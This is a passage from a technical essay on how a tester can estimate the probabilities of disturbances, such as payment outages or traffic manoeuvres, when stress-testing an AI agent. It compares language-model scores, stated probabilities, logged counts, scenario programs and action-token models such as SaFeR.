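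The tester writes K wordings of each event, calculates the variance of each event's scores, and averages these variances over the events to get σ². Potash uses the same calculation to separate two kinds of inconsistency in models' stated probabilities. The probabilities from GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were inconsistent by the same average amount, 0.26 in log-odds. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several wordings would reduce them, but Gemini's persisted in every wording, so asking again would not remove them.

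Variation between wordings also distorts the regression. If V is the variance of the events' average scores and the tester uses the mean of K wordings, random wording effects multiply the slope by

$$\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2/K}.$$

If the standard deviation is 2 nats between events and 2 nats between wordings of the same event, a model with perfect ratios would show a slope of 0.5 with one wording per event and 0.8 with four. A slope of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the log-probabilities are twice as spread out as they should be or that they are noisy. Noise would also scatter the points around the line, but Model C's points all lie within 0.14 nats of it, so noise can't explain its slope.

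Scoring structured fields avoids most of this variation. But the operations log must still define each code, so the tester should reword those definitions and the scoring context too.

To test how the measure handles added detail, the tester compares pairs such as "the payment service fails" and "the payment service fails because its certificate has expired". The comparison has to use the probabilities of the events, not of single texts describing them. The measure fails the test if the added detail raises the probability by more than sampling error could explain.

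A tester should also check that an event's probability moves in the right direction as its cause gets stronger. For example, three slow-payment entries in a row should make an outage at least as likely as one entry does. In a similar test in *OptimismBench*, all five models moved the probability in the wrong direction on 28% to 33% of the English items. For Gemini Flash 3, the rate was 47% in Japanese. That test used stated probabilities, but a tester should run the same check on token probabilities, in every language the marketplace uses.

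### Rescoring the top failures

A search for the most likely failure favours scenarios whose probabilities the scorer overestimates. Suppose 1,000 failures are equally likely and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 nat. The top-ranked failure will have an error of about +3.2 nats on average, which makes it look about 25 times as likely as it is. A second model from a different family has partly different errors, so it should rank such a failure lower.

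The tester should also rescore at another temperature, since token-by-token cooling can reorder complete records and runs.

Rescoring a list of failures can't add any that the first search missed, so the tester has to run the search again with the second scorer and check each list for failures missing from the other. Even identical lists wouldn't prove that the ranking is right, because the two models may share a reporting bias.

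### Counts from logs, wording from the model

The simplest alternative is to use logs to estimate an explicit distribution over structured events, and use the language model only to write the notices and messages. If the model writes ten notices for one event and the agent overspends in three of the ten cases, the estimated probability of that failure is 0.3 times the probability of the event. This assumes the generated notices resemble real ones.

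The method needs records that include uneventful rounds, and it works poorly for events that have hardly ever occurred. If an event is absent from 10,000 independent rounds, its rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A cautious tester can use that upper bound as the probability. The same problem arises sooner for combinations of fields, because there are many more combinations than events.

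When the only records are written reports, a language model can turn them into fields that the tester can count. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, used GPT-4o mini to read US crash reports, which combine a written summary with a sketch. The model filled in fixed fields for weather, road layout, vehicles and the traffic rule that a driver broke, then checked each field against the report. Compared with fields that people had filled in, it was right every time on weather and roads, 98% of the time on vehicle movements and 97% of the time on broken rules. Counts from such a database would give only the frequency of each record among crashes, P(x | F, s), so the tester would need separate data on ordinary traffic to get P(x | s).

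### Scenario programs

A probabilistic scenario program defines the distribution in code. *Scenic* (2020) introduced a language for writing such programs, which assign distributions to the features of a scene and the behaviour of its agents. A program of about 20 lines can generate a different scene of bumper-to-bumper traffic on every run. In an example from *ScenicRules* (2026), the car's target speed and braking force are written as ranges that anyone can read and dispute.

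For the marketplace, part of such a program might look like this, in an invented notation:

```
slow   = the last entry reports slow card payments
outage = yes with probability 0.04 if slow, otherwise 0.0067
length = under 5 minutes (0.6), 5 to 60 minutes (0.3), over an hour (0.1)
```

After an entry about slow payments, an outage of over an hour has a probability of 0.004, or −5.5 nats. An engineer who thinks this is wrong can point to the number responsible, but nobody can do that with a language model's billions of parameters. Scenic programs can also contain hard constraints, such as that two cars may not overlap. Each constraint rules out some scenes, so the tester has to divide the probabilities of the remaining scenes by the chance that a random scene satisfies it. That chance can vary with the state, which can change the ranking of runs.

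A scenario program has a weakness: someone has to choose its numbers, and in code a guess looks as reliable as a measurement. When a report leaves out details such as exact speeds, Safa and colleagues' pipeline represents them with distributions or default values. It generated 2,000 variations per scenario, and these consistently led to the intended traffic violations in simulation. This makes them good tests, but it does not show that the distributions match how often drivers behave in these ways.

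Language models can also write the programs themselves. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chat2Scenic* on 123 descriptions from crash studies, vehicle regulations and a driving benchmark. Their system writes a program one component at a time and looks up similar code and documentation for each. Its programs compiled 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a method that assembles existing code and 16% for one that writes the whole program at once. A program that compiles can still contain the wrong probabilities. For example, the system sets the weather to clear noon when a description doesn't clearly specify it. A tester who used that program as a disturbance model would be giving clear noon weather a probability of 1.

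N-gram models score a text from counts of short word sequences. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses one. The likelihoods take little compute, don't depend on any large language model, and can be checked against the individual counts. However, they measure how common the wording is rather than how common the event is.

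### Asking the model for a number

A tester can also ask a language model directly how often payment services fail. Wagner and Abend recommend asking directly for event probabilities, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this approach, at least for events that are not very rare.

Stated probabilities are more coherent than token probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li and colleagues checked whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. With the same Qwen3.8-27B weights, the violation of this rule was 0.293 for first-token probabilities and 0.122 for stated ones. It was 0.064 for Jev. In Potash's tests, models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. The two most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and was persistently inconsistent on a few items.

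In Nafar and colleagues' experiments, the probabilities that the non-reasoning models stated were all closer to the networks' tables than a uniform distribution was. The probabilities of answer tokens such as "True" did worse than random numbers. This counts against reading answer tokens as frequencies, but it doesn't directly test a base model that predicts the next entry in a neutral log. In seven of eight models, asking about each option separately and rescaling the answers worked better than asking for the whole distribution. For token probabilities, the advice is instead to list all the options in one question, so a tester who asks for numbers should try both formats on recorded events.

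Forecasting tests show how well stated probabilities match real outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. However, the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024. In a direct contest that Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The gap was 20 points a year earlier.

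Good accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, using only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were about equally accurate, but their calibration errors were 5.8 and 11.0 percentage points. Access to documents improved accuracy for all eight models and calibration for seven. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without documents. In some of these cases, they applied sound evidence to the wrong event because the topic was similar. A model asked about one payment provider could likewise rely on evidence about another provider's outages.

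*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark. The prompt described the other agents and gave their results. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. The tester should likewise include any related counts in the prompt.

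None of these results shows that a model can distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. A calibration error of 1.6 percentage points is larger than the probability of a payment failure. Wang and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while forecasting 1% instead of 0.1% for an event that occurs once in 1,000 rounds raises the expected score by only 0.00008. Potash used only events with true probabilities between 10% and 90%. Stated probabilities therefore have the least support for rare disturbances, which matter most in a stress test.

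*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for averages in narrow groups, such as the cholesterol of adults with certain conditions, and compared the answers with estimates from small random samples. The models' answers were about as accurate as estimates from five observations. On health data, o4-mini was closer to the truth than a five-observation estimate in 74% of cases, but closer than a 30-observation estimate in only 38%. On salaries, the figures were 37% and 9%. Newer models may do better, but a marketplace with thousands of recorded rounds has little to gain from such estimates for its common events.

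They are more useful as a starting point for rare ones. Nafar and colleagues' formula treats the model's probability q_i for option i as if it came from α imaginary rounds, and adds the real counts c_i:

$$p_i=\frac{\alpha q_i+c_i}{\alpha+\sum_j c_j}.$$

Suppose a model assigns revised orders a probability of 0.5% and the records contain one revision in 1,000 rounds. With α at 100, the combined estimate is (0.5 + 1)/1,100, or 0.14%. If the records contained no revisions, the estimate would be 0.05% instead of zero. The tester can choose the α that gives the lowest log loss on later records.

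*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) uses an easily copied control in which the model gives every estimate twice, once with the real names of the variables and once with labels such as "feature_1". If the estimate for "payment service fails" stays about the same when the event is relabeled "event 3", the model is contributing no knowledge of payment services. Once the numbers have passed such checks, the tester should store them in a table before the search starts, because a search that requested a new number for each scenario could exploit the model's inconsistencies.

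### Tokens that are actions

Driving research has a closer counterpart to the radar-based aircraft model, and it uses the same kind of network as a language model. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, train a transformer on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each of its tokens is a movement, made up of an acceleration and a rate of turning. Both have 63 possible values, so the vocabulary has 3,969 tokens. Given a map M and the traffic so far, the model assigns a probability to each vehicle's next movement. The probability of a scenario S from a starting state s₀ is

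$$P(S\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(w_t\mid s_{<t},M),$$

which has the same form as the AST objective.

To create a dangerous situation, SaFeR takes control of one vehicle near the car under test. Twice a second, it finds the 20 most probable tokens for that vehicle and picks the one that brings the vehicle closest to the car. A second network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, estimates whether the car could still avoid a collision. SaFeR gives a large penalty to tokens that would make a crash unavoidable, which deals with the problem of the oncoming car that swerves at the last moment.

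Cui and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 scenes from each of two data sets. They measured the collision rate with the car repeating its recorded path. To check whether the scenarios remained survivable, they measured the solution rate using a planner that reacts to traffic.

| Method | Waymo: collision rate | Waymo: solution rate | nuPlan: collision rate | nuPlan: solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
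| SaFeR | 76% | 87% | 76% | 80% |
| ADV-BMT, an earlier method | 92% | 32% | 88% | 31% |

Without the penalty for unavoidable crashes, SaFeR's collision rate on the Waymo scenes rose to 83%, but its solution rate fell to 53%. The results also depended on the number of permitted tokens. With ten instead of 20, only 20% of the scenes led to a collision. With 50, the collision rate was 79%, but the vehicle's speeds differed much more from recorded speeds.

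SaFeR uses likelihood only as a cutoff, so the twentieth most probable token counts as much as the first. The method makes 16 choices over eight seconds. A run whose chosen tokens each had a probability of 0.5% would have a log-probability of −85 nats, and a run whose tokens each had a probability of 20% would have −26. Both runs could stay within the permitted region, although the second is e⁵⁹ times as likely as the first. Cui and colleagues do not report the probabilities of their scenarios, but a tester could add up log P_θ over the chosen tokens and use the total directly in the AST reward.

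This total would be closer to a true disturbance model than a language model's score. A motion token is the disturbance itself, so its probability isn't split among different wordings of the same event, and every eight-second run has the same number of tokens. The training data also reflects how often behaviours occur, at least in the places and times recorded, because sensors record uneventful driving as well as near misses, whereas writers choose what to mention. The model can still be wrong about rare manoeuvres, for which it has few examples. Its realism score fell from 0.77 on the Waymo data to 0.68 on nuPlan, which it had not trained on, though the rival models' scores also fell.

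A marketplace could build something similar from its event logs. The tokens would be coarse actions such as "reply after two minutes", "cancel" or "repeat the order", and a small model would learn to predict the next action from the state. A language model could then write the message that goes with each action.

### Matching the source to the use

| Use | Evidence required | Recommended source of probabilities |
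|---|---|---|
| Finding any failure | Only that the disturbance could happen | None needed; a language model can propose scenarios freely |
| Choosing between close variants of one scenario | Right order on recorded pairs; little variation between wordings | A base model's total log-probability, with a fixed template and a neutral context |
| Ranking different kinds of failure | Same order as the recorded rates; agreement between two scorers' searches | Logged counts for events, with language-model scores only for fields that have no records |
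| Weighing likelihood against severity | Slope near 1 with little scatter, including the costly events | Logged counts, with requested probabilities as pseudocounts for rare events |
| Comparing two versions of an agent | A difference larger than the measured errors, after searches for both versions' failures | One explicit distribution or scenario program for both versions |
| Estimating the total probability of failure | Right absolute rates for the events that cause most failures | Logged counts, or a model trained on recorded actions |
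| Scoring messages from agents whose model the tester can run | Same model version, prompt and sampling settings as in deployment; real shares of each kind of agent | The deployed model's own token probabilities |
| Simulating customers | Real shares of each customer type; recorded actions within each type | Customer records for shares and actions, with a language model for the wording |
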